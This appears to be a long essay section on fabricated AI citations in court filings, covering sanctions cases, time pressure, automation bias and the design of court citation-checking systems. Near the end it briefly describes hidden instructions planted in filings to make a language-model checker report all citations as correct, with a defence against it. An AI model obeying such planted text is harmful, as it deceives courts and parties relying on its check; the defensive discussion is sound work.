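Judges also need to know how they must respond to a report. CEPEJ recommends that they never have to justify departing from an AI system's suggestions. That makes sense for suggestions about the result, and for software that produces many false warnings. But the check would be of little use if a judge could ignore without explanation a report that a cited case does not exist. A court could require the judge either to correct the citation or to attach a copy of the case, which would settle whether the case exists and leave the legal question to her.

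Occasionally, a correction will affect the result. If a fabricated case was the only support for a ruling, the judge has to find another basis for the ruling or change it. A checker's report would influence that decision, but so would a letter from one of the lawyers, as in *CorMedix*, or a successful appeal. Shahid filed her petition in October 2023, and an appeal court did not order a new hearing until June 2025.

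## How time pressure weakens review

Every check described so far takes time, and a reviewer who is short of time can skip the check and still sign, since the signature doesn't show whether the check was done. Reviewers may sign without checking because they have too little time for the document, because AI text looks as if it needs no checking, or because several people sign and each relies on the others. An employer or court may also respond to the time AI saves by demanding more output, which leaves less time for review. These causes often overlap, but they need different remedies.

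### Too little time for one document

In June 2025, Gurpreet Kaur was in immigration detention in New York State, facing deportation to India. Her lawyer, Dennis Desmarais, asked a federal court for emergency help, and the court requested a further brief. Judge Anne Nardacci recounts in *Kaur v. Desso* (2025) that Desmarais went to an urgent care clinic with a respiratory infection four days before the brief was due, and that he said he lost three days of work. He used Claude to help with research and drafting and did not check the result. The brief contained invented quotations attributed to four real Supreme Court decisions.

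Desmarais admitted knowing that AI tools invent quotations. He had considered asking for more time but suspected that the judge would dislike the request, since his client had asked for urgent relief. Nardacci answered that he could have asked the court or the government for a short extension. She had already temporarily barred Kaur's removal from the district, so a short delay would probably not have led to Kaur's deportation, though it might have kept her in detention longer.

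The government's lawyers pointed out false quotations two days after Desmarais filed, and he still had not corrected them by a hearing four days later. Nardacci found bad faith and fined him $1,000. The fine was below the usual range of $1,500 to $15,000, partly because of Desmarais's illness and the emergency timetable.

Searching four opinions for the quoted words takes minutes, so lost working days don't fully explain the omission. People in a hurry tend to skip steps that nobody will notice are missing, and unchecked quotations don't make a brief look unfinished the way a missing argument does.

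Other lawyers have given the same explanation. Jason Greaves, a partner at Binnall Law Group, told a California federal judge in May 2026 that he had used Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). The motion included invented quotations. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, says Charlotin's database shows that time pressure makes the problem worse. But these explanations come from people facing punishment, for whom being rushed is a better excuse than not bothering to check. The database also leaves out busy lawyers who checked their citations, so it can't show how much difference the pressure made.

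The dates in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, suggest that lack of time is not always the problem. Overstock filed a motion on 13 June 2025 to exclude the testimony of Lexos's technical expert. Sandeep Seth, a lawyer for Lexos, wrote a first draft of the reply on 28 June and used ChatGPT "as a shortcut" to find cases. For a second draft, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion. The reply he filed on 7 July, nine days after the first draft, contained invented quotations, a non-existent case and real cases that did not support his points.

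Seth's mother and aunt were in hospital at the time, and both died within weeks. He said he had intended to check the citations, but either thought he already had or forgot in his "scrambled state of mind". Judge Julie Robinson was sympathetic, but noted that he could have asked a colleague for help or asked the court for an extension, for which he had good cause. A written list of checked and unchecked citations might have helped him more than a few extra hours, because he wouldn't have had to rely on memory.

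### Text that looks finished

Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output, can make a review fail even when there is enough time for it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person accepts something false that the machine produced, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A lawyer who files a quotation invented by a chatbot makes an error of commission, and a clerk who doesn't open a case because a citation checker raised no warning makes an error of omission.

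*Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana, shows how strong the bias can be. A lawyer named Wilkins had Claude draft a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who found invented quotations. Wilkins then asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it. Claude had invented more material, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) takes its title from Judge Jerry Edwards Jr.'s description of what happened. Edwards found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decisions cited.

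On 18 May 2026 Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 and, as The Straits Times reports, sent him on a three-hour course. Edwards found it hard to understand how someone who had just seen the tool fail could rely on it alone to repair the brief. Wilkins may have treated the tool's corrections as he would a colleague's, since a colleague who learns that a quotation is false usually checks the opinion. A language model without access to the opinion can only write another plausible quotation. Feldman made a similar mistake in *Flycatcher* when he relied on repeated AI review.

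AI text also lacks the usual signs of careless work. David Cooper, the local lawyer in *Lexos*, had once noticed an incomplete citation in a colleague's draft, looked up the case and corrected it. He read the faulty briefs in full, but no citation drew his attention, so he didn't check any. A chatbot fills in every part of a citation, so a reader who looks only for gaps and oddities is likely to approve it.

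People don't always favour AI, however. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke on German academic theses, in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. An AI label might therefore make a legal reviewer more sceptical. But the experiments measured opinions of quality, so they don't show whether a sceptical reviewer would check the sources.

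### Five signatures and no check

None of the five lawyers who signed the two faulty briefs in *Lexos* verified the citations. The amounts in the table come from Robinson's order and Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*.

| Lawyer | Role | What he did before filing | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Main author | Took citations from ChatGPT without checking them | $5,000 |
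| Christopher Joe | Lead lawyer | Looked at neither brief | $3,000 |
| Kenneth Kula | Senior lawyer working on another motion | Read neither brief and was abroad on holiday | $3,000 |
| David Cooper | Local counsel | Read both on the day they were due, without checking citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell | Junior associate | Wrote other parts of one brief and made small edits to Seth's work | None |

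Each man had a reason to think the citations were someone else's job. Cooper relied on Seth and Doell. Doell was not supposed to second-guess a lawyer with thirty years' experience. Joe and Kula left the briefs to Seth and pointed to their firm's ban on AI, but the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked for a different firm. Seth had not told any of the others that he had used ChatGPT.

If five people each had an even chance of checking a brief and decided independently, the chance that nobody checked it would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. In *Lexos*, each lawyer's presence gave the others a reason not to check, so their decisions were not independent. Five signatures can then offer less protection than one, since a lawyer working alone knows that nobody else will check the brief.

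Robinson held that no signer can delegate the duty of reasonable inquiry. She found that all five had violated Rule 11, including Doell, whom she did not fine because of his "untenable position." Joe and Kula could have avoided the violation by not signing. Cooper's failure also mattered because his signature, as local counsel, made the citations look more reliable than they were. Out-of-state lawyers in that court must file through local counsel, whose name gives a brief a presumption of legitimacy.

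In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over legal fees, an out-of-state lawyer on each side drafted briefs with AI, and the briefs were filed under the signature of a Mississippi lawyer who had not read them. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, used a drafting program called First Drafts. Her local colleague, Shauncey Ridgeway, discussed the substance of drafts with her but not the citations. Kathryn Williams, for the city, used research software, and Judge Sharion Aycock found that Williams knew it was not designed to cover Mississippi law. Her local colleague, Mark McClinton, had let her add his signature to earlier filings that he hadn't read, and he didn't know she was filing these briefs.

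Judge Aycock, of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, could not find six of the cases that the two sides cited. The lawyers learned only from her order that their own filings cited invented cases, so checking by the opposing side, which worked in *Kaur* and *Lexos*, had also failed. She fined the four lawyers a total of $8,000 and described the case as a warning about serving as a "rubberstamp". Her order does not mention any lawyer blaming a lack of time, so shared responsibility can apparently reduce a review to a formality even without a tight deadline.

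Williams, a partner, ignored her firm's written policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output. Aycock treated that as evidence of bad faith, so the policy made Williams's position worse and did not protect the court.

### When saved time becomes a higher target

Suppose a lawyer works 40 hours a week, drafts a brief in eight hours, and spends two more checking its 24 citations at five minutes each. She can finish four briefs a week. If AI cuts the drafting to three hours, the time she has to check each brief depends on how many briefs her firm now expects.

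| Weekly target | Time per brief | Left for checking | Citations she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 briefs, no AI | 10 hours | 2 hours | 24 of 24 |
| 8 briefs, with AI | 5 hours | 2 hours | 24 of 24 |
| 10 briefs, with AI | 4 hours | 1 hour | 12 of 24 |
| 12 briefs, with AI | 3 hours 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 of 24 |

The firm can double its output without weakening the review. Beyond that, every extra brief reduces the time left for checking, because each one still has to be drafted. At a target of twelve briefs, she leaves 20 citations in each one unchecked. If AI supplied those citations at GPT-5.1's measured error rate of 6.57%, about 1.3 per brief would be false on average. The firm might not notice, because it can count briefs every Friday but may not hear about a false citation for months.

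Liu and colleagues describe a related effect across the whole legal system, citing Chang's (2026) argument based on the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient engines could increase the use of coal. If AI makes each filing easier to produce, people may file more, so the total work of checking can grow even if models make fewer errors. When the filer skips that work, opponents, clerks and judges have to do it. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose court in Laredo, Texas, has one of the country's busiest dockets, complained of having "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations, according to Bloomberg Government.

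This is the least documented of the four causes. None of the lawyers in these cases blamed an output target. But sanctions orders are unlikely to contain such evidence, because a lawyer who blamed a target would be accusing his own employer or partners.

### Experiments on speed and review

The best experimental evidence on AI and legal work comes from students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 127 law students at two American universities. The students completed six assignments, such as writing an email to a client or analysing a complaint. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry et al., 2024), the trial's registration, describes these as typical work for a junior lawyer. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned students to use OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, the retrieval-based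 research tool Vincent AI, or no AI.

Both tools improved the quality of work in four of the six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* reports productivity gains of 34% to 140%. An earlier trial with GPT-4, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), also found large gains in speed, but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

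The results on false content were less encouraging. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations at about the same rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations. Minnesota Law says that Vincent AI reduced hallucinations, presumably compared with o1-preview. The false statements were in work the students handed in, so whatever checking the students did had missed them.

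The trial compared tools and assessed finished work. It didn't compare deadlines or count how many planted errors each student caught, so it didn't measure the effect of time pressure on review. The students also didn't answer to a client or a court, and both AI products date from 2024.

A second trial, by Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz, appeared in April 2026 and involved about 100 upper-year students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The students used AI to combine legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, Schwarcz discusses the surprising result that students who used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it. This is evidence that AI help doesn't necessarily weaken people's grasp of the law, but someone who understands a problem well may still miss a false quotation.

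The evidence for judges is more indirect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies that found anchoring in judges, where a first figure or suggestion pulls later judgments towards it. It also lists studies of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An AI draft could plausibly trigger both. A judge who reads a fluent draft first may look for reasons to keep its result, but studies of judges working without AI can't show how often that happens.

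Most research on automation bias comes from other professions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites a systematic review from medical informatics and studies of national security and personnel selection. The effect may differ in size for legal review, because someone checking a brief repeats a dull task dozens of times, while a doctor looking at a software alert makes one decision about one patient.

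*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the judges, research attorneys and staff of Los Angeles Superior Court. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. These judgments are a good subject for research on review because no opponent is there to catch a mistake.

No published experiment appears to measure how many planted errors judges find in AI-assisted drafts, with or without time pressure. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design, but recruiting enough judges would be hard. Researchers could give judges or clerks the same draft with one planted misrepresentation, randomly assign them ample or little time, and count how many find it. They would need about 80 people in each group, or 160 in total, to have the standard 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 60%.

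### What a gain in throughput leaves out

Some courts report far larger gains than those in the student trials. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) states that AI tools in Argentina have increased case processing by nearly 300%. The article gives no figures for accuracy, appeals or reversals, and does not name the court or the type of case.

A 300% increase in the cases a judge decides means four cases in the time one used to take. Suppose a simple case took 60 minutes and now takes 15. If the judge used to spend 45 minutes drafting and 15 reviewing, a system that eliminated the drafting would produce the whole gain without shortening review. If the judge used to spend 30 minutes on each, the same gain would leave at most 15 minutes for review, half the previous time for catching errors. The 300% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether review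 time fell.

The error rate matters more as volume grows. A court that decides 100 cases a month and gets 5% wrong makes five mistakes. At 400 cases and the same rate, it makes 20 mistakes but decides 380 cases correctly instead of 95. That is probably an improvement if the other 300 cases used to sit in a queue for years.

Reversal rates alone would not settle the question, because people with small claims may not be able to afford an appeal, and an appeal court can miss the same false citation as the trial judge. A court could instead draw a random sample of AI-assisted decisions and have another judge decide each case from the file without seeing the draft. It would need to do the same for older decisions of the same type, because two judges sometimes disagree even without AI.

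### The case for speed

Court delays also harm people. Bloomberg Government reports that a shortage of federal judges has created backlogs and left litigants waiting. Kaur's case was urgent. If a rule on checking had prevented her lawyer from filing anything, she might have lost her chance to answer the government's arguments, which could have hurt her more than a brief with false quotations.

Supporters of AI can also point out that a false citation doesn't always change the result. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they are right about the law. In *Withers*, Williams similarly argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this and adopted another court's view that lawyers whose invented authorities turn out to match real law have had a "stroke of pure luck". A court that reduced the penalty for such luck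 would also reward lawyers for not checking when they feel sure of themselves.

The better argument for speed is that lawyers can spend the saved time on review. In the example above, AI saves five hours of drafting per brief, and a complete check takes two hours. The student trials make such savings believable and show that work can become both faster and better. A firm can use AI without moving from eight briefs to twelve.

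Skipping the check can also take more time than it saves. Aycock had planned a trial in *Withers* for 23 March 2026. She cancelled it because of the false citations, disqualified both local lawyers and ended the out-of-state lawyers' permission to appear. Both clients then had 60 days to find new counsel, and the court would dismiss Withers's case unless he found a lawyer or told the court that he would represent himself.

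### Making it harder to sign without reading

A reviewer can guard against anchoring on the AI's account of a source by reading the source first. For each citation, she would open the cited page, write one line on what the court decided, and only then look at the brief. This takes longer, and the 2026 student trial gives some reason to think that people don't always need to read the source first to learn the material well. A sensible compromise is to let people explore a subject with AI but require them to read the source first in the final check of each citation that matters to the result.

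Planted errors can show whether a review is working. Suppose a firm adds 10 false citations to drafts over several months, and its reviewers catch eight of them along with four real errors. Their detection rate is about 80%, so the drafts probably contained 4 / 0.8 = 5 real errors, of which one got through. In general,

real errors ≈ real errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found).

With only ten planted errors, the true detection rate could be between about 44% and 97% (at 95% confidence), so a firm would have to pool results over a long period. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. For example, an invented reporter is easier to spot than a slightly stretched holding. The firm also has to keep the altered text out of the filing system, because a deliberately false citation in a court order would be hard to explain. Early drafts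 reached the public docket by mistake in both Neals's and Wingate's chambers.

Protected review time means that drafting stops early enough for someone to check the final text. Cooper received the *Lexos* briefs on the day they were due, although Lexos's lawyers had had more than three weeks to respond. An internal deadline two working days earlier would have given him a realistic chance to check them. If a citation changes after that deadline, a person should check it again. Wilkins has promised something close to this, with "a human with a law degree" making the last check before filing.

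When an emergency makes two days impossible, the lawyer can follow Failla's advice and leave out any citation there is no time to verify. Half an hour is enough to open six authorities. But a lawyer can easily satisfy a minimum review time by leaving a document open on the screen.

Recorded reasons for accepting a citation are harder to fake. The reviewer enters her name beside each citation, copies the sentence that supports the claim, and adds a few words on why it is enough. With such a record, Seth could have seen whether he had checked his cases, and the other signers would have seen the blank spaces. At one minute per citation, the record adds 24 minutes to the review of the example brief. A firm should occasionally check a few entries against the opinions, because a hurried reviewer can ask a chatbot to fill in the reasons.

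Robinson ordered Seth and Joe to file written descriptions of how their firms would verify legal authority. Seth had proposed never again using AI to find cases, and Joe's firm already banned AI. She considered both insufficient because a ban doesn't make anyone responsible for opening the cases.

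## Keeping verification from delaying the courts

If courts checked every citation themselves, the time pressure would shift from lawyers to court staff. *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget* (Slomanson, 2026) describes this happening in California, where judges have to verify authorities more aggressively with limited resources. A court therefore needs a way to catch most false citations without delaying decisions.

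### How a little checking causes a long delay

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a court receives 80 filings a month and its staff can handle 100. If filings arrive at random and the staff take them one at a time, the average time from arrival to completion is roughly

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

This gives 1/20 of a month, or 1.5 days. If new checks cut capacity to 85 filings, the time rises to 1/5 of a month, or 6 days. A 15% drop in capacity makes the delay four times as long because the court loses most of the spare capacity it used to catch up after a busy week.

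A little checking is enough to reduce capacity from 100 filings a month to about 85. If the staff work 160 hours a month in total, they have 96 minutes per filing at a capacity of 100 and 113 at a capacity of 85. Opening three citations at five minutes each would use most of the extra 17 minutes.

A rise in filings can increase a court's backlog just as slower work can. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented cases rose from a long-term average of 11% of non-prisoner federal civil cases to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of other cases stayed the same, total cases would rise by about 7%. The same rise would take the example court from 80 filings a month to almost 86, which is above its capacity of 85, so its backlog would grow every month.

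Self-represented cases also generate more work now. According to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*, the same researchers found 158% more docket entries within these cases than before generative AI. The timing suggests that AI contributed but doesn't show how much of the increase it caused.

### Checking every citation or only the flags

Suppose each of the 80 filings has 15 citations, so the court receives 1,200 citations a month. At five minutes each, checking them all by hand would take 100 hours. The staff already spend 128 of their 160 hours on other work, so they have only 32 hours left and can't check every citation.

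They could instead have software check every citation and review only the ones it flags. At the rates used earlier (2% of citations false, 84% of false ones flagged, 10% of genuine ones flagged), the software would flag about 138 citations. Reviewing those would take about 11.5 hours, and the software would miss about 4 of the 24 false citations.

| Method | Staff hours a month | False citations missed | Average time per filing |
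|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 24 | 1.5 days |
| Every citation by hand | 100 | 0, if staff make no mistakes | Grows without limit |
| Flags only | 11.5 | About 4 | 2.5 days |
| Flags left after a second database search | 2.7 | About 4 | 1.7 days |

The last row assumes, as before, that a second database clears nine in ten of the false alarms and none of the true ones.

Five minutes per flag may be too low an estimate, because flagged cases are often hard to find. At fifteen minutes each, the 138 flags would take 34 hours, capacity would fall to about 79 filings a month, and the backlog would grow. With the second database, the remaining 32 flags would take 8 hours and the average time would be about 2.1 days. A court that wants to avoid delays should therefore spend first on reducing false alarms.

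### What courts use now

No court appears to have published results from screening all its filings for false citations on arrival. There also seem to be no published figures for the staff time per flag, the cost per filing or the effect on waiting times, so the table above relies on assumptions.

Companies sell such screening to courts. BriefCatch (2026), which makes legal-writing software, announced in March that it was offering its checker, RealityCheck, to its federal and state court clients. RealityCheck looks up each citation in legal databases, then uses AI to check quotations and holdings. BriefCatch reports that the checker found every citation error the Fifth Circuit had identified in a brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*, and seven more. But this test covered a single brief that a court had already found faulty, and the announcement gives no false-alarm rate. eCourtDate's *AI Detection*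 advertises a similar product that screens filings and sends doubtful items to a person, but a vendor's page doesn't show that any court relies on the product.

The best measurements from court work concern a different task, the review of default judgments. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* began with an audit of 188 debt collection cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. Of these, 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller judgment, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

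*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports a test of an AI assistant that cites the documents behind its answers. The assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%, compared with people working without it. The gains were largest for legal requirements that involve searching many documents. These figures are the best results rather than averages, and the assistant checked debt records, not case law. Still, they show that software can make a court's review faster and more accurate when it leads the reader to the right page.

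Judges' use of AI is uneven. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports that about 15 of 135 San Diego County judges (10% to 12%) responded to a survey. Several judges who had tried AI stopped using it after it produced inaccurate information. According to Saxena, the National Center for State Courts now lets judges try AI tools in a practice setting first.

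Official databases with built-in checks are also mostly not in place yet, though CEPEJ recommends them for European courts. The nearest American equivalent is CourtListener. Hicks (2026) says in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that CourtListener will soon add dockets and filings from courts in five states. Free Law Project has also connected it to several AI assistants so they can search real cases before answering.

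Most courts have so far relied on rules for filers. The latest comes from the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which now requires a human to review every filing that uses AI, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026).

### What the filer should supply

A court can save its staff time by having the filer link each citation to a copy of the authority and attach a short verification report. Oregon Courts already tell people who use generative AI to confirm that every cited case exists, that every quotation appears in it, and that every paraphrase is objectively reasonable in light of what the case says. The report could have a column for each of these checks, with the name of the person who did them and the sentence that supports the claim.

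Some software already produces part of such a report. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes Clearbrief's version, in which the signing lawyer can click on each citation and review any problem in context. Clearbrief matches Westlaw numbers to cases in other databases, and users can upload a copy of any case it can't display.

Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who has worked on AI, proposes a court rule that would require a working link for every authority. In National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), he argues that lawyers would discover a fabricated case when they tried to link to it. As precedent, he cites New York's Commercial Division, which hears business disputes and in 2020 authorised its judges to require links to legal authorities in electronic filings. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks to Curb Fake AI Legal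 Cases* (2026) repeats a claim that Illinois will be the first state to adopt Roberts's rule, but no court document appears to confirm this.

Tyler Maulsby, who represented one of the lawyers in *Mata*, doubts that links are enough because AI can invent a link as well as a case, eDiscovery Today reports. Most leading legal AI tools already provide links, but lawyers still file fake cases because they don't open the links. Software can catch invented links by accepting only approved websites and comparing the case name on the linked page with the one in the brief, but it can't detect whether the lawyer read the page. Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* adds that the rule could burden small firms that lack support staff.

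Ryan Walter goes further in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026). He would require lawyers to attach a copy of every case they cite, and the court's filing system would reject any document with a copy missing. He reasons that a fabricated case has no text to attach. But Mata's lawyers submitted texts of their invented cases, which ChatGPT had written. The software would therefore have to compare each copy with an independent source, and a person would have to examine any case the source didn't contain.

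In Florida, a verification report would probably need a statewide rule, because of the Florida Supreme Court's ban on local disclosure and certification requirements.

### Screening at filing

As soon as a filing arrives, the software should check that every cited authority exists and send the result to the filer within minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest screening at or even before filing. If filers can run the court's checker on a draft, they can correct a false citation before anyone else has to deal with it.

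The court should accept a flagged filing instead of rejecting it. About 10% of the genuine citations in Liu and colleagues' appeal briefs were missing from CourtListener. If each citation independently has a 10% chance of being missing, an honest filing with 15 citations has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of including at least one missing citation. A system that rejected filings for missing citations would turn away most honest filings of that length, some of them on the last day before a deadline. Walter's version would do better because it compares citations with the attached copies, but a misread abbreviation could still cause someone to miss the deadline.

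The software should also screen all filings, not just those that seem to be written with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. A citation check avoids this uncertainty because it only tests whether the cited case exists, and it also catches human errors.

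Database lookups are fast enough to run on everything, but checking quotations and holdings with an AI agent takes much more computing. Liu and colleagues divided 245 briefs into 5,648 excerpts, or about 23 per brief. In their test, GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 actions per excerpt. At that rate, a whole brief could take up to about 350 actions, though the real number would be lower because some excerpts contain no citations. A court could reserve these checks for contested motions and its own draft orders.

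### The right to answer a flag

Staff would review each flag and search for the case in a second database. If they still can't find it, they should ask the filer about it before the court takes any adverse step. Adverse steps include sanctions, striking the filing, and quietly giving the argument less weight. To prevent the last of these, the judge shouldn't see unresolved flags. At the rates used above, only about one flag in seven identifies a false citation, and a judge who saw the false alarms might come to distrust an honest lawyer.

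The notice can be short, with the citation, the databases the staff searched, and a deadline of, say, three working days for supplying a copy of the case or a correction. The filing would keep its original date. If the matter is urgent, the judge can decide it in the meantime without relying on the flagged authority.

The Arkansas Supreme Court used a much more demanding version in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. April Ward and Minor Child*. It ordered a lawyer, Dana McClain, to explain in writing why it should not sanction her and to submit the full text of every opinion and statute in her brief. It also required a sworn affidavit describing the AI tools she had used, the documents she had uploaded, and the prompts she had written. The order gave her a chance to answer before any penalty, and it suits a case where the court already suspects misconduct. It would be excessive for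 a single missing citation, and the prompts may contain privileged material that the court doesn't need for checking whether a case exists.

Court staff can send such notices without involving the judge, much as they might ask about a missing signature. They should not send notices about whether a real case supports an argument, because that is a legal dispute that belongs in the other side's brief or at a hearing.

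### What a person has to read

In a high-risk decision, someone at the court should read every authority on which the result depends, whether or not the software flags the citation. To find these authorities, the judge can ask of each one whether the result might change if the draft had misstated it. If a ruling cites 40 authorities and depends on five, reading those five at half an hour each takes two and a half hours.

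A court could allocate its checks like this:

| Document | Software | Court staff | Judge or law clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine request, such as a new hearing date | Existence | Flags | Reads nothing extra |
| Contested motion | Existence and quotations | Flags and a random sample | Reads the authorities in dispute |
| Ruling on liberty, housing or child custody | Existence, quotations and later history | Every citation | Reads every authority on which the result turns |
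| Order drafted by one side's lawyer | Existence and quotations | Every citation | Reads the main authorities before signing |

The last row matters because the order may not be checked again once the judge signs it. Saxena reports that a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking citations the parties had submitted.

The allocation should depend on what is at stake, which the amount of money doesn't always show. A $2,000 debt judgment may lead to an eviction, while a company may hardly notice a loss of $200,000. Staff should also be able to move a case into a stricter row, for instance when only one side has a lawyer or nobody has appeared to oppose the claim.

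### Sampling what the software passes

Even a good checker will pass some false citations, so the staff should open a random sample of those it did not flag. If a share *p* of the unflagged citations is false, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple rule. If the sample contains no errors, then with 95% confidence the true rate is at most about

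3 / *n*.

If 60 sampled citations are all correct, the rate of false citations is therefore probably no higher than 5%. That is a loose limit, because 5% of the 1,062 citations that pass without a flag each month in the example would be 53 false ones. The true number is about 4, and a sample of 60 has only a 20% chance of including any of them.

The sample is more useful if the court combines the results over time. After ten months of checking 60 citations a month, it would expect to have found about two errors in 600 citations. That would give a rough estimate of how much the checker misses, for five hours' work a month. If the court found no errors in the 600, the rate would probably be below 0.5%, provided the software had not changed over that period.

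The reader should check each sampled citation in full, including whether the quotation is accurate and whether the case supports the proposition. Repeating the database lookup would add little, but reading the cases can show how often lawyers misrepresent real authorities, which an existence check can't detect.

Lawyers already use this method to review documents in large lawsuits. Software separates the files that seem relevant from those that don't, and lawyers read a random sample of the rejected files to see what it missed, which they call an elusion test. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal judge in New York approved software-assisted review under a protocol that included such a sample.

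The comparison is limited because parties who search for documents only have to make a reasonable effort and can miss some relevant ones without breaking the rules, but a single false citation can decide a custody case. Sampling can show a court whether its checker works well in general, but it can't replace reading the authorities behind a high-risk decision.

### How the system could fail

About 118 of the 138 monthly flags in the example are false alarms. People who see that many tend to start clearing flags without checking them. If the staff wrongly cleared one in five of the true flags, the court would find only 16 of the 24 false citations instead of 20. Running the second database search before anyone sees the flag would help. So would separating "no record found", which is often a gap in the database, from "this reference belongs to another case", which is usually a real error. The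 staff could then deal with the mismatches first.

Lawyers and judges may take a filing with no flags as proof that the law in it is right. The software's report should therefore use "found in CourtListener" instead of "verified", and list what the software did not check. The court's rule should add that a clean report doesn't satisfy the duty to read. Roberts's model rule similarly leaves lawyers solely responsible for describing each authority fairly.

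Checking citations won't catch some serious mistakes, because a brief can contain them even when every case it cites is real and accurately quoted. Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

The invisible instructions described earlier could make a language model report every citation in a filing as correct. An ordinary database lookup is safe from this because it doesn't follow instructions. For the later checks, the court can extract the visible text from an image of each page and compare it with the text stored in the file. A person would review any large differences. Poor scans also cause differences, so staff shouldn't assume that someone meant to deceive the court.

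The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts warns that linking AI tools to data sources across a court increases the risk of a confidentiality breach. Sealed filings should therefore stay on the court's own computers, or the checker should send out only the list of citations.

### Buying a checker

A court that depends on one company may have to accept its price increases and mistakes. If local law firms use the same product before filing, they will miss the same errors as the court, so the court's check will find less. CEPEJ advises courts to start from the problem and consider conventional software before generative AI. A database lookup is enough to check that cases exist. CEPEJ also wants courts to compare full costs, including licences, maintenance, security and energy as well as the purchase price.

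Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), based on 17 interviews, urges courts to adopt professional legal AI with links to sources and audit trails, which record how the system reached its results. These features are sensible, but Thomson Reuters sells such systems and so has a commercial interest in recommending them.

Before signing a contract, a court could test each product on the same set of its own past filings, with some errors planted in them, and count the errors it finds and the genuine citations it wrongly flags. Liu and colleagues suggest using LePhantomCite for this purpose. A public benchmark is a good start, but the court should keep its own set secret. The contract should let the court repeat the test after every major update and move its records to another supplier. It should also cover failures of the checker, during which the filing system should accept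 documents as usual and check them later.

A court with several divisions could run the kind of pilot CEPEJ recommends by adding the checker to one division at a time, in random order, and comparing divisions that have it with those that don't yet. The court would record the days from filing to decision, the minutes staff spend on each flag, the share of flags that are false, and the errors in the random samples. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop the pilot, such as an increase of more than one day in the average waiting time.

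### Equal access to checkers

Lawyers can buy tools that check a whole brief at once. Hicks explains that CourtListener's free lookup page checks one citation at a time, and that pasting in a longer passage returns a result only for the first citation. The bulk service is also free but requires some programming. A self-represented person with 15 citations therefore has to do 15 searches, and may find no answer for a case available only on Westlaw.

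Roberts's model rule would exempt self-represented people from providing links. This spares them a burden, but they account for 59% of the American decisions in Charlotin's database, so the rule would miss most of the known problem. A better rule would excuse them from the links but still have the court run its software on their filings. The court could offer the same checker free on its filing page and on courthouse computers. When the software can't find a case, the staff should search a commercial database before asking the filer for a copy that he might have to pay for.

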